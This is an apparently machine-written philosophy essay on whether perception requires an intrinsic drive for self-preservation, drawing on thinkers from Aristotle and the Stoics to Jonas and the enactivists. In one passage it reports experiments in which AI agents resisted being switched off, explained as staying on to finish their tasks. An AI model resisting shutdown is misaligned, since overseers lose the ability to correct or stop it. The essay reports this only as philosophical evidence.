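# Does perception require an intrinsic drive for self-preservation?

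## What exactly is being claimed?

Perception is the means by which animals and people find out about their surroundings through the senses. Engineers use the same word for the part of a robot or a self-driving car that turns camera and radar signals into an estimate of what is nearby. Philosophers of mind have long disagreed about whether the word means the same thing in both cases, and one answer starts from biology. Living things tend to act so as to keep themselves in existence; they have a self-preservation drive. Some philosophers and scientists hold that nothing can perceive without such a drive of its own, because only for a being with something to lose does anything in its surroundings matter. From there the argument about machines is short:

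1. Perception requires an intrinsic drive for self-preservation.
2. Machines have no such drive.
3. So machines do not perceive.

The first line is the perception premise, and the second is the machine premise. If both are true and each word means the same thing in every line, the conclusion follows.

Some people who assert the machine premise are arguing about something other than perception. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, writes that "machines have no such intrinsic drive towards self-preservation", whereas organisms have one because they continually make and maintain themselves (autopoiesis). Jaeger infers that machines lack natural agency, the capacity to set and pursue one's own goals, and that without agency they cannot have true general intelligence. Jaeger also denies that algorithms can become conscious, which would presumably rule out conscious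 perception. But the argument goes from drive to agency to intelligence, so a conclusion about perception would need the perception premise from another source.

The philosopher Dieter Wandschneider (2022) comes closer to the whole argument in *Hegel's phenomenology of the 'animalic soul' and the dementia of sense*. He builds on Hegel's remark that only a living being feels lack. On this view, an animal perceives everything in relation to its own survival. A self-driving car that finds no parking space switches to a search routine, but as a car it lacks nothing. Yet Wandschneider grants that "the robot too has perception", though this perception has no significance for the robot. A forum essay, *Why I Don’t Believe in True AGI*, makes the whole argument, claiming that software that recognises a lion with 99.7 percent accuracy does not really perceive, since it "has no self to protect". The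 two texts largely agree about what the machine does but disagree about whether to call it perceiving.

### Detection, representation, experience

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the air warms. At a set temperature, the strip breaks a circuit and the heating stops. This is an example of *detection*, in which a state inside a system varies reliably with something outside it and affects what the system does. The light receptors in the eyes of bees and people also detect in this sense.

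*Perceptual representation* requires more. The state must present an object or property in the world, and it can be accurate or inaccurate about it. If someone puts a lamp next to the thermostat, the heating will go off in a cold room. The strip has responded correctly to its own temperature, so the mistake is that of the person who put the lamp there, not the thermostat's.

The philosopher Tyler Burge has proposed an influential account of what would make a mistake belong to the system, which Adams and Maher describe and attack in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*. For Burge, the mark of representation is perceptual constancy, which means that the system represents a property as the same while the stimulation at the senses changes. As you walk around a square table, the image on your retina keeps changing shape, but you still see one square table. Frogs do something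 similar with size. Later work showed that a frog responds to the real size of an object, near or far, although researchers once thought it snapped at any small dark spot moving across its retina. The retinal image alone does not determine the object's size, so the visual system has to settle on one likely cause among many, and in unusual conditions it settles on the wrong one.

A bee looking for its first flower is an example. Orbán and Plowright (2014), in *Getting to the start line*, review experiments on bees that have never met a flower and report that they rely heavily on sight. Orbán and Plowright also saw one such bumblebee extend its tongue towards a photograph of a flower. That alone could be a misfired reflex, so the stronger evidence that bees represent colours is their colour constancy, the ability to track a petal's colour through changes in the light that reaches the eye. Hempel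 de Ibarra, Vorobyev and Menzel (2014), in *Mechanisms, functions and ecology of colour vision in the honeybee*, list colour constancy among the properties that honeybee vision shares with human vision, and bumblebees have similar colour vision. On Burge's criterion, the bee therefore represents colours, and the bumblebee at the photograph plausibly misrepresented what was in front of it.

*Conscious perception* is perception that there is something it is like to have. A person looking at a fire engine detects light of certain wavelengths and represents the engine as red, and the red also looks a certain way. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014), Burge distinguishes representing the engine as red from how the red looks, since two people could both correctly perceive it as red while the look of red differed between them. Whether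 anything looks any way at all to a bee is an open question. Hardly anyone thinks that a thermostat has experiences. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for assessing whether AI systems are conscious, and uses a thermostat and a human being as the two cases that any sensible method has to get right.

So the thermostat detects, the bee very probably detects and represents, and the person does all three. The distinction between detecting and representing is the least secure part of this account. Adams and Maher object that a constancy mechanism has only a derived standard of accuracy. They argue that a system has its own standard only if it can change its behaviour when it has been inaccurate. The objection bears on the perception premise because having needs is one candidate for what makes an error count as an error *for* the system.

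### What counts as a drive

In the weakest sense, a thing has a self-preservation drive if it behaves in ways that tend to keep it going. A bacterium swimming towards nutrients has one, and so do some machines. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) discusses experiments in which AI agents resisted being switched off in adversarial tests. If "drive" means only a pattern of behaviour, the premise that machines have no such drive is already false, and its defenders must mean something else by the word.

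A drive for self-preservation may mean homeostatic regulation, which keeps a system's internal quantities within the limits it needs to keep functioning. The human body holds its core temperature at roughly 36.5–37.5 °C, and an overheated mammal sweats or pants until it is back in range. A thermostat also holds a temperature steady, but it regulates the room's temperature, and a freezing room generally doesn't damage the thermostat.

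Or they may mean a felt urge. Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, use breathing to show that the body can regulate a need without our feeling it. Most of the time the body balances its blood gases without our noticing. In a burning building the automatic routine fails, carbon dioxide builds up, and the need for air becomes an overwhelming feeling of suffocation. They propose that an animal feels a need when routine no longer meets it and the animal has to try something new. Similarly, a person may not notice a full bladder until the end of a long lecture. Most of what keeps a body alive is therefore a drive in the regulatory sense but not a felt urge, so an argument that relies on felt urges has to establish much more than one that relies on homeostasis.

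The drive must also be intrinsic, meaning that it comes from the system's own way of existing. A drive is derived if it serves some other goal or if a designer put it there. The resistance to being switched off that Chin discusses is derived because it serves another goal. An agent with almost any task has a reason to stay switched on, since it cannot finish the task otherwise. Chin attributes the resistance to this logic and rejects any appeal to a survival instinct. A self-driving car's avoidance of collisions is also derived, because the aim of keeping the car in one piece is the manufacturer's.

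Wandschneider considers the objection that natural selection is also a kind of programming, so it should not matter where self-preservation came from. Wandschneider replies that self-preservation in the car is one feature among others, added for someone else's purposes, while an organism descends from a long line of survivors and its whole existence is organised around staying alive. Wandschneider puts considerable weight on the natural origin, but that seems to be the weaker part of the reply. If a laboratory assembled a living cell molecule by molecule, the cell would owe its organisation to a designer but would still have to take in food to go on existing. Jaeger appears to allow for such a case, predicting that artificial general intelligence, if it ever arrives, will come out of a biological laboratory. The stronger part of the reply is that an organism exists only as long as it keeps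 doing what preserves it, while a parked car does not have to do anything. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* reports a similar thought from the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, that a robot has no need to look after itself as long as people keep it powered, wired and at a comfortable temperature.

The premise about machines also has a strong and a weak version. Jaeger holds that no purely algorithmic system could be an agent, even inside a robot body. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a general theory of agency, claims only that in conventional present-day machines, goals and repair still come mostly from outside the machine. Because this claim is about current design, it supports the conclusion that today's machines do not perceive, but not that future machines cannot.

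### What "requires" has to mean

Few dispute that perception evolved because it helped animals survive, but that doesn't settle whether a machine needs a drive for self-preservation to perceive. Hearts also evolved because pumping blood helped animals survive, yet a heart-lung machine pumps blood during surgery without any interest in surviving. What animals needed may even be a poor guide to what a machine needs. Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025), in *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*, argue that mammals had to be able to tell the present moment from an imagined one because both run through the same neural circuits, so imagining a predator could set off a real fight-or-flight response. A machine built without those inherited reflexes would not have this problem. Their subject is awareness of the here and now, which is narrower than perception, but the same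 reasoning applies.

A second claim people make is that bodily need always *influences* perception. Even if hunger, fear and fatigue affect everything that any animal sees, it doesn't follow that a system without them sees nothing, because something can influence every perception without being what makes it a perception.

The argument needs the much stronger *constitutive* claim that nothing could count as perceiving without the drive, because the drive is part of what perceiving is. Being a widow requires a marriage in the same way. In the interview with Muñoz-Suárez, Burge defines constitutive dependence as depending on something "for what it is to be a given mental state". Burge does think that perception depends constitutively on causal relations to the environment, but does not include self-preservation. On Burge's account, the job of a perceptual state is "to get something right, not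 to get something done".

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, do make a constitutive claim of the required kind. They hold that the self-sustaining activity of a living body is what makes it a subject of experience at all, and that perceiving rests on this. If they are right, no amount of engineering on the camera side will help, since the missing ingredient belongs to the definition. (A law of nature to the same effect would also do the job. But no survey of evolved animals could establish such a law for things built on quite different lines.)

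### Where the argument can slip

If "perception" means detection throughout the argument, the conclusion is that machines detect nothing. That is false, since a thermostat detects temperature. The argument is valid, so at least one premise must be false, and anyone who accepts that machines have no intrinsic drive must also accept that detection doesn't require one.

The perception premise is most plausible when it is about conscious perception. Solms and colleagues take affect (feelings such as hunger or fear) to be a prerequisite for every other kind of consciousness, including conscious sight. They cite several prominent neuroscientists who agree, and acknowledge that some of their philosophical assumptions are controversial. If they are right, and machines have no feelings, then nothing looks red to a machine. This version of the argument does not settle whether a car's vision system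 represents, and can misrepresent, the pedestrian in front of it.

The fallacy is to defend the premise about perception as a claim about experience and then apply the conclusion to representation too. The forum essay encourages this by conceding that the software picks out the lion, then saying that "perception without subjectivity isn't perception at all", which is a decision about how to use the word "perception". Wandschneider mostly avoids the fallacy by granting the robot a more limited kind of perception from the start.

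The meaning of "drive" can shift in the same way. Solms and colleagues base the perception premise on felt needs. Jaeger bases the machine premise on self-production, which a bacterium has and which Jaeger says requires no cognition or intention. Someone who takes one premise from each has to show that the two drives are the same, or at least that a machine that lacks self-production must also lack felt needs.

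### What would count against each premise

Refuting the perception premise requires showing that something perceives and that it lacks the drive. If perception means representation, the evidence would be perceptual constancy together with the possibility of error. If it means experience, the evidence would be the subject's reports or, where it cannot give them, less direct signs. The drive must also be absent in the sense the premise intends. A person who feels no fear but sees perfectly well would count against the claim that perception requires felt fear, but not against the claim that it requires homeostasis, because that person's body still regulates its temperature. Organisms that sacrifice themselves raise a similar difficulty. Jaeger explains most such cases by the benefit to relatives, and regards human suicide as an exception that takes considerable effort against an instinct that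 is still present.

A living thing that has the drive but does not perceive is not a counterexample, because the premise is only that the drive is necessary for perception, not sufficient.

Defining perception cannot settle whether it requires a drive for self-preservation. Sritriratanarak and Garcia define perception as sensing the outside world and translating the data into internal symbols, accurate or not. By that definition, many machines without such a drive perceive, so the claim is false. Including self-preservation in the definition would make the claim true, but this would be equally uninformative because the answer would still follow from the choice of definition. To test the claim usefully, we must identify perceivers by criteria both sides accept before we ask about their drives.

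A single existing machine with an intrinsic drive would refute the machine premise as a claim about present machines. A convincing demonstration that such a machine is possible would refute the stronger claim that no machine could ever have such a drive. Solms and colleagues offer a candidate, a simple software agent in a virtual world that must balance three competing needs to stay "alive". They say that it has goals of its own and that a wrong inference about its needs moves it towards oblivion. A sceptic will point out that the researchers chose the needs, that the death is an event inside a simulation, and that the computer running the program is in no danger whatever the agent does. A physical machine would be harder to dismiss if it stopped working unless it found its own energy and repaired its own damage, with nobody standing by to do it and no further task for which it was staying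 in working order. Such a machine would refute the argument's second premise, but this would not show that the machine perceives anything.

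## In older philosophy, which comes first, perceiving or striving to survive?

Philosophers have linked perception with self-preservation since Aristotle. Most held that an animal needs perception to survive. The perception premise is the reverse claim, that perception requires an intrinsic drive for self-preservation.

### Perceiving in order to survive

Aristotle argues at the end of *On the Soul* (in English at Classics in the History of Psychology, an online collection) that an animal that moves around needs senses to find food and would starve without them. By "soul" he means the capacities that make a body a living one, so even a plant has a soul. Every living thing can feed and grow, but plants can do this without sensation because they stay where their food is.

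Aristotle argues that no animal can live without touch. An animal's body is always in contact with other bodies, and without touch it couldn't avoid some and take others. He counts taste as a kind of touch, since food nourishes only by contact. He also observes that too much light or noise ruins only the eye or the ear, while too much heat or cold kills the whole animal. He says sight, hearing and smell are for living well, but that animals that move around need to perceive at a distance to survive.

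So in these chapters survival depends on touch, but that doesn't settle whether something with no life to lose could have a sense of touch. Two of Aristotle's other claims give the perception premise more support. Earlier in the work he says that among mortal beings the capacity to perceive never occurs without the capacity to feed. He compares this to the way a square contains a triangle, which suggests that he meant more than a regular coincidence. He also argues that even the simplest animals, which have only touch, feel pleasure and pain and must therefore have desires. If he is right on both points, every mortal perceiver feeds itself and wants things. But a capacity to feed is not an urge to survive, and the desires of the simplest animals follow from what they feel, so in their case too perceiving comes first.

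Descartes gives the senses much the same purpose in the last of his *Meditations* (1641). He argues that we have sensations so that the mind can learn what benefits or harms the whole that it forms with the body. Sensations are clear enough for that, he concludes, but a poor guide to what things are like in themselves. For example, a star makes no bigger impression on the eye than a candle flame. Someone walking up to a fire feels warmth and then, too close, pain. Nobody thinks the fire contains anything like the pain, and Descartes sees no better reason to think it contains anything like the felt warmth.

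Descartes says that the mind is not in the body as a sailor is in a ship. If it were, a person would notice a wound as a sailor notices a broken plank, by understanding that something was damaged, without feeling pain. He uses the comparison to argue that human minds are joined more closely to their bodies. But it also describes a mind that learns of damage without feeling pain, and Descartes doesn't treat such a mind as incoherent. He holds that pain, hunger and thirst, and apparently all sensation, require a body. This is a weaker claim than saying that nothing could learn about the world without a drive to survive.

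Nicolas Malebranche, a French priest who built on Descartes, was even more critical of the senses. In his main work, *The Search for Truth* (1674–1675), he lists them among the chief sources of human error, according to the encyclopedia entry *Malebranche, Nicolas (1638–1715)*. He blames "our false and misleading senses" for the belief that the body itself can feel, when in his view only the mind can. Yet he doesn't think the senses are defective. He holds that whatever the soul thinks through the body, it thinks for the body's sake. Seeing an apple, imagining its taste and wanting it all help to keep a person alive. He says we can't see a mite's teeth because such sharp sight would do little to preserve us.

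For Malebranche, the needs of the body explain what people perceive and how well they perceive it. This is a strong claim about influence, but the perception premise requires more than influence. It is also harder to use Descartes or Malebranche to argue that machines can't perceive, because both say that God arranged for the senses to serve survival. On their view a designer gave the senses their purpose, as with the self-driving car, yet neither philosopher concludes that people don't really perceive.

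### Perceiving oneself first

The Stoics, a school that began in Athens around 300 BC, came closest to reversing the premise that perception requires a drive for self-preservation. They held that an animal first seeks to preserve itself, and rejected the view that it first seeks pleasure. The ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius, in *Vitae philosophorum* (English edition 1925), quotes Chrysippus, the third head of the school: "The dearest thing to every animal is its own constitution and its consciousness thereof." An animal's constitution is the way its body and soul are put together. On this view, an animal must already have some awareness of itself to care about staying alive.

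In *On Instinct in Animals*, the 121st of his letters to his friend Lucilius, the Roman Stoic Seneca argues that animals have this awareness from birth, because they can use their limbs without being taught. He considers the objection that they move correctly only because moving wrongly hurts. He replies that a tortoise on its back feels no pain but keeps struggling until it is upright, and that a small child keeps trying to stand even though falling makes it cry. These examples count against the idea that fear of pain explains all such movements. But a simple righting reflex would also keep the tortoise struggling, so its behavior may show only that it detects which way up it is.

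Seneca's other evidence is about predators. A hen runs from a hawk but not from a peacock or a goose, though both are much bigger than the hawk, and chicks fear cats but not dogs before either has harmed them. He explains that an animal feels that it is made of flesh, and so has some idea of what can cut, burn or crush flesh. He also attributes the fear to an inborn desire for self-preservation, and says of animals that "they could not survive except by desiring to do so". Seeing the hawk *as a threat* does seem to depend on this drive, since a hen that didn't care about its life would presumably not see it that way. But it doesn't follow that the hen would not see the hawk at all, since it sees the goose, which is no danger to it.

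The fullest version of the argument comes from Hierocles, a Stoic of the second century AD, whose *Elements of Ethics* survives on a damaged papyrus. In outline it runs as follows:

1. An animal differs from other things in having perception and impulse.
2. An animal perceives its own parts and what they are for. A bull puts its horns forward in a fight, and a tortoise pulls its soft parts under its shell.
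3. A newborn animal already perceives things outside itself. It makes for its mother's milk, or cries when the cold air hits it.
4. Whoever perceives something outside also perceives being affected by it. To feel heat is also to feel oneself getting hot.
5. So an animal perceives itself from birth.
6. It must be pleased with what it perceives, displeased, or indifferent. If it were displeased or indifferent it would perish, and nature would have formed it for nothing. So it is pleased.
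7. An animal that is pleased with itself treats itself as its own and holds itself dear (the Greek term is *oikeiōsis*). That is why it does whatever it can to stay alive.

In Hierocles's account, the striving to survive comes last, as a consequence of self-perception. He even explains a baby's fear of the dark this way, saying that with nothing to see or hear, the baby gets an impression of its own annihilation. This is an order of explanation, not of time, since he thinks animals have both self-perception and self-love from birth. So he offers no example of an animal that perceives without striving, but he does deny that striving comes first. If he is right, the perception premise can hold only if perceiving and striving each depend on the other.

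Some of Hierocles' animal examples are fables (hunted beavers do not bite off their own testicles), but his argument doesn't need them. The fourth step matters more. He supports it with a theory that nobody would defend now, in which the soul is itself a body, mixed with the flesh as fire is with red-hot iron. The soul presses outwards, the flesh presses back, and the effect travels to a ruling part in the chest. His better evidence is that sleepers pull the blankets over a cold limb and protect a wound from knocks, but this suggests that what he calls perceiving oneself includes a good deal of mere detection of the body's condition.

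The sixth step assumes that nature has purposes. Natural selection could replace that assumption, since animals indifferent to their own survival would leave few descendants. But selection would favour anything that kept an animal alive, including a drive that didn't require self-perception. For example, few people would say that a seedling grows towards the light because it perceives itself and is pleased by what it perceives. So Hierocles gives a coherent alternative to the perception premise, but he doesn't prove that alternative.

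### Striving without perceiving

Spinoza's *Ethics* (1677) contains probably the most famous statement that everything tries to preserve itself. In proposition 6 of the third part, Spinoza writes that each thing strives, as far as it can by its own power, to persevere in its being. In proposition 7, he identifies this striving, or *conatus*, with the thing's actual essence.

The proof begins from the idea that only something external can destroy a thing. The definition of a thing says what it is, and nothing in what it is could cancel it. Spinoza infers that each thing opposes whatever could take away its existence. Since a thing can do only what follows from its own nature, this opposition is just its nature at work. (Critics have long objected to the inference. A thing could contain nothing self-destructive and still put up no resistance when something else came along to destroy it.)

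The proof doesn't mention life, feeling or the senses, so it applies to a stone as much as to a dog. A stone counts as one thing because its parts keep a stable relation to each other, and its striving consists in maintaining that relation. If this is what "a drive for self-preservation" means, the perception premise is true but trivial, because every perceiver is a thing and every thing strives. The machine premise is then false, because a car is also a thing and therefore strives.

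Spinoza believed that all bodies are animate to some degree, so he may not have wanted a sharp line between perceivers and everything else. But he explains why some minds perceive more than others by how many ways their bodies can act and be acted on at once. This explanation rests on the complexity of the body because, in his view, everything strives. Anyone who wants the drive to separate perceivers from stones therefore needs a narrower notion of it. An obvious candidate is the striving of things that must act to persist, since an animal that does nothing soon dies even if nothing disturbs it, while an undisturbed stone persists.

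### When need gives perception its meaning

Hegel comes closer to that narrower notion. In his account, as Wandschneider presents it, life is like a chemical reaction that keeps restarting itself instead of ending. Plants and single cells preserve themselves this way, but only animals have souls, because they have to search for food and therefore have to perceive. So far this matches Aristotle's view, and it implies that self-preservation alone is not enough for perception.

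Hegel's remark about lack adds that an animal needs food to be what it is, yet the food is outside it. A hungry animal therefore encounters food as a missing part of its own existence. Wandschneider infers that even a robot whose perception matched the animal's in every technical respect would never register that anything was missing *from it*, and calls this absence of significance the robot's "dementia of sense".

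This makes the drive constitutive of the significance of what an animal perceives. It doesn't follow that the drive is constitutive of representation, and Wandschneider doesn't argue that it is. Wandschneider goes further about conscious perception, proposing that it emerges from a system in which perception, valuation and behaviour work together and the valuations serve self-preservation. If that is right, conscious perception may well be impossible without such a drive.

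The support for this is weaker. One of Wandschneider's examples is a new pair of glasses, which makes the stairs seem to come towards the wearer until they have learned to move with the glasses on. This suggests that how things look depends partly on practice in moving, but it doesn't show that the wearer's survival has anything to do with it. Wandschneider also asks why an animal should taste sweetness when its body could simply measure glucose and react. Wandschneider answers that higher animals guide their behaviour by the scene they are conscious of, so the glucose has to appear in that scene. But this assumes that there is a conscious scene and leaves the harder question of why there is one unanswered.

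The biologist Jakob von Uexküll made a related point about a much simpler animal in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934). A female tick has no eyes, but her light-sensitive skin guides her up a twig. She waits there, possibly for years, until butyric acid from a passing mammal's skin makes her let go. If she lands on hair, the contact sets her crawling, and when she reaches a warm bare patch she bores in and drinks. She will drink any liquid of the right temperature through a membrane, even if it isn't blood.

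Uexküll called an animal's own surrounding world its *Umwelt*. It contains only what the animal can notice and do something about, so a tick's world leaves out the colour of the leaves and the song of the birds in the wood around her. This is a persuasive account of how an animal's way of life selects what it responds to, but it supports the perception premise less than it may seem to. The tick's responses look like detection, with no sign of perceptual constancy, and an engineer could build a device that reacted to the same few cues. Uexküll denied that the tick was a mere machine and said there was a subject at the controls, but he didn't derive that subject from a drive to survive. After her meal the tick drops off, lays her eggs and dies, so feeding doesn't keep her alive for long.

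Most of these philosophers hold that perception serves survival, which is a weaker claim than that survival is a condition of perception. Hegel's remark about lack comes closest to the stronger claim, but a defender of that claim still needs an argument from having something to lose to having a world to perceive. The philosopher Hans Jonas later tried to supply one.

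## Why do Jonas and the enactivists say that only a being that can die has a world?

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) was a student of Martin Heidegger, who held that human beings are always concerned with their own existence. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Jonas attributed this concern to all living things. He argued that even a single cell has something at stake in what happens around it, because it has to keep working to exist. The enactivists, who think minds develop from the activity of living bodies, later combined his ideas with a theory from cell biology.

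### From metabolism to a world

Jonas starts from metabolism, the constant exchange of matter between an organism and its surroundings. A stone stays the same stone because its material stays put. An animal's body replaces its material all the time, and the animal would die if the replacement stopped. In a passage that Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, quote, Jonas says that organisms "only exist because of what they are doing". The argument runs roughly as follows:

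1. An organism keeps its form by constantly exchanging its matter. If the exchange stops, it dies.
2. So its existence depends on its own activity, and that activity can fail.
3. A being in that position has a concern for its own continued existence.
4. The matter it needs is outside it, so its concern for itself turns it towards what is outside.
5. Things outside therefore matter to it, for example as food or as danger. It has a world.
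6. A being whose existence didn't depend on its own activity would have no such concern. Nothing would matter to it, so it would have no world.

The sixth step excludes machines. Ezequiel Di Paolo, an enactivist who also works on robots, explains it in *“The Phenomenon of Life”, by Hans Jonas*, his review of the reissued book. Jonas thought that a goal-seeking machine has only derived purposes, because pursuing its goal does nothing to keep the machine in existence.

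"World" is a technical term here. Weber and Varela distinguish an organism's environment, the physical impacts it receives, from its world, which is how it evaluates those impacts from the standpoint of keeping itself going. This is close to Uexküll's *Umwelt*, but adds the claim that an organism has such a world because it could perish.

So far the argument applies to plants as much as to animals. But a plant is usually in contact with what it needs, while a fox may have to catch a hare on the far side of a field. Jonas thinks this is why perception, emotion and movement belong together in animals (quoted in Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux, 2020, *The Dialectical Dynamic of Life’s Self-Preservation in Hans Jonas’ Philosophical Biology*). Perception lets the fox detect the hare from a distance, emotion keeps it wanting the hare from the time it gets hungry until it has caught it, and movement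 takes it to the hare. Di Paolo adds that metabolism makes this possible by storing energy for the animal to use later.

Jonas thinks perception and emotion help an animal survive, but have also become part of what it is trying to preserve. If lasting were all that mattered, he says, life should never have started. An animal that perceives and feels strives to preserve itself as a perceiving, feeling being.

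This makes the drive much richer than an urge to keep the heart beating, but also harder to treat as the foundation of perception. If the animal strives to preserve its perceiving, among other things, then its striving presupposes that it perceives. At most, the drive and perception depend on each other, and Hierocles's account would allow no more than that.

### Does a cell that makes itself have a purpose?

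Jonas had no detailed theory of how matter could organise itself in this way. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed one in Santiago in the early 1970s. In a living cell, a network of chemical reactions makes the cell's components, including its membrane. The membrane holds the reacting molecules together so the reactions can continue. Maturana and Varela called this self-production autopoiesis. A system is autopoietic if its components keep regenerating the network that makes them and also set the system apart from its surroundings as a unit.

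Varela later used the theory to answer Kant, who had described an organism as both cause and effect of itself. Kant thought that people can't help judging organisms to be purposive, but he denied that anyone could know whether the purposes are real. Weber and Varela argue that they are real, because a cell that produces itself thereby has the purpose of keeping itself going. A second purpose follows from the first, because the cell has to treat whatever it meets as good or bad for its own continuation. Enactivists call this *sense-making*.

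Their standard example is sugar. Sucrose has the same chemical properties everywhere, but it is food only when a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to stay alive. On this view, the bacterium gives the sugar a significance that it doesn't have as a chemical.

It is uncontroversial that nothing would be food in a universe without eaters. But petrol is likewise fuel only if some engine can burn it, and nobody concludes that petrol means something to a car. Weber and Varela could reply that a bacterium keeps itself in existence by using what it takes in, whereas a car doesn't keep itself in existence by burning petrol. That difference is real, but they still need to show why it makes sugar meaningful to the bacterium from its own point of view, and not just something that affects it.

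The theory of autopoiesis doesn't establish this. Hverven and Netland (2021), who defend Jonas, note in *Projection or encounter?* that the original version was explicitly free of purposes. Maturana continued to hold that a living system does at each moment what its structure and circumstances make it do, and that purposes belong to an observer's description. On this view, a biologist who says that a bacterium swims *in order to* feed is relating its present movement to a later result that plays no part in producing it. Varela accepted the same biology but concluded that purposes are real. That conclusion must therefore rest on something beyond the biology, and in *Life after Kant* much of that support comes from Jonas.

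### Why Di Paolo adds adaptivity

In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), the enactivist Di Paolo argued that self-production, or autopoiesis, is all or nothing, so it can't make one situation better than another. A bacterium surrounded by sugar and one with only enough left for a few minutes are both producing themselves. The definition of autopoiesis doesn't rank one situation above the other, so the second bacterium would never count as badly off, even just before it fell apart. Sense-making needs degrees, since food can be more or less plentiful and a danger more or less close.

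Di Paolo's remedy was adaptivity. An adaptive system can survive only within certain limits, but it can register whether it is approaching them and turn back before it crosses them. The philosopher Evan Thompson accepts this correction. Thompson (2011) explains that bacteria swim up a sucrose gradient because more sucrose is better for them than less, and that self-production alone can't explain why more is better. He concludes that something without adaptivity wouldn't even be recognisably alive.

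This is a clear improvement, partly because biologists can check whether an organism is adaptive, whereas "concern" is hard to observe. But a system must detect its own condition to register that it is nearing a limit. Some detection is therefore part of what gives an organism a stake in things, so the organism doesn't have that stake before it can detect anything.

Machines can also do something that looks like adaptivity. A robot vacuum cleaner detects that its battery is low and returns to its dock before it runs out. An enactivist will rightly say that a flat battery doesn't destroy the robot. The proposal must therefore be that a system has to both produce itself and regulate itself against breaking down.

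It is still unclear whether the combination amounts to value for the system or only to complicated self-regulation. Barrett, who has examined how enactivists came to talk about value, describes the original theory as purely proscriptive, meaning that it only ruled out whatever would end the system's self-production. Barrett finds it hard to tell whether Weber and Varela mean anything more than this by "value", and thinks that adding adaptivity doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

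### Flames and frozen embryos

Step 1 has exceptions. A clinic can keep a human embryo frozen for years with its metabolism practically at a standstill, and it may develop normally once thawed. The frozen embryo hasn't died, although it has stopped the activity that supposedly constitutes its existence. Jonas could reply that it doesn't interact with a world either. That seems fair, but the example blurs the contrast between organisms, which must keep metabolizing, and machines, which someone can switch off and on.

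Step 3 has the opposite problem, because it seems to imply that too many things have concern. A candle flame melts wax, draws it up the wick and burns the vapour, and the heat melts more wax. The flame keeps its form while matter passes through it, and it goes out if the process stops. If depending on one's own activity were enough for concern, the flame would have it.

The philosopher Miguel García-Valdecasas makes this objection more generally in *On the Naturalisation of Teleology* (2022), arguing that non-living processes such as autocatalysis, in which a reaction's products speed up the reaction, meet the defining conditions of autopoiesis without having any purpose. An enactivist might reply that most such reactions don't make a boundary. But in 1992 the chemists Bachmann, Luisi and Lang reported micelles, tiny clusters of soap-like molecules, that speed up the production of their own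 molecules. These micelles at least separate an inside from an outside, and hardly anyone would say that they want to survive.

García-Valdecasas also objects that theories of this kind fail to identify a beneficiary, and without one it makes no sense to say that anything is good *for* the system. He adds that self-organising processes tend to use up the conditions they depend on. A flame burns through its candle and does nothing to make it last, so it is hard to describe it as striving to survive. He still thinks there are purposes in nature, and that they arise where several self-organising processes constrain one another so that none exhausts what the others depend on.

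Hverven and Netland report that enactivists leave open whether flames and tornadoes have the most basic kind of purposiveness, but say there is no sign that they can regulate how they interact with their surroundings. A flame, for example, doesn't seek out fresh wax when the candle runs low. Di Paolo and Thompson (2014) also describe the later theory as an extension of the original one, perhaps even a departure from it, so objections to bare autopoiesis don't automatically apply to the later theory.

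Adaptivity seems to exclude the flame and the micelles, but it doesn't settle for whom an adaptive system's regulation is good. The natural answer is "for the system", but a critic can accept that as meaning only that the regulation keeps that system going, and deny that anything matters to the system.

### Is it all projection?

To explain how anyone could know that a bacterium is concerned about anything, Jonas says that "life can be known only by life". He imagines a god who is a pure mathematician and knows the world only as extended matter. This god could follow every particle passing through a cell and still miss that the cell was an individual keeping itself going. People can recognize this, Jonas thinks, because they are living bodies themselves.

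Villalobos and Ward (2016), in *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science*, call Jonas's inference anthropomorphic because he takes concern and desire from human experience and attributes simple forms of them to every organism. They say this conflicts with a basic rule of science against unexplained purposes in nature, so enactivists should either give up the inference or explain what kind of science could allow it. They offer Maturana's theory as a way to study the biological roots of the mind without anthropomorphism.

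Hverven and Netland reply with several arguments from Jonas. One is that scientists exclude purposes as a matter of method and didn't discover that there are none. If they look only for prior causes, they won't find a purpose even if one exists. This seems right, but it only shows that the absence of purposes from scientific explanations doesn't disprove them.

Another argument is that nobody can consistently deny that purposes exist, since anyone who argues against them has the purpose of convincing someone. Hverven and Netland accept that this establishes purposes only in people. Jonas appeals to evolution to extend them further. Humans descend by small steps from much simpler organisms, so it would be strange if purposes had begun with us. It would be strange to deny that chimpanzees have purposes, but small steps can lead to something new. Humans have teeth and descend from organisms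 that had none, so our descent from simple organisms doesn't show that those organisms had purposes.

Part of the defence concerns how people recognise life. In *Organism and Freedom*, a manuscript unpublished until 2016, Jonas describes someone who finds a lizard by the road and tickles it with a stalk of grass to see whether it is alive. Hverven and Netland argue that people recognise living things by their behaviour, before forming any theory of metabolism or examining their own minds. If so, we don't find a purpose in ourselves and then project it onto the lizard.

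Hverven and Netland concede that Jonas isn't consistent about this. A few pages later he says that we know about sensing only from within ourselves. He also tends to grade other creatures by how much they resemble humans, which Hverven and Netland consider a weakness.

The account is fairly convincing for lizards but less so for bacteria, which people encounter only through instruments. Impressions of purpose can also mislead. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving, and nearly everyone described characters who chased and fought one another. Hverven and Netland accept that such mistakes happen and say that a closer look usually corrects them. But a closer look at a bacterium shows a chain of molecular signals, which doesn't settle the dispute. Maturana would say that the chain is the whole explanation, and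 Jonas would say that it is all his mathematical god could ever have found.

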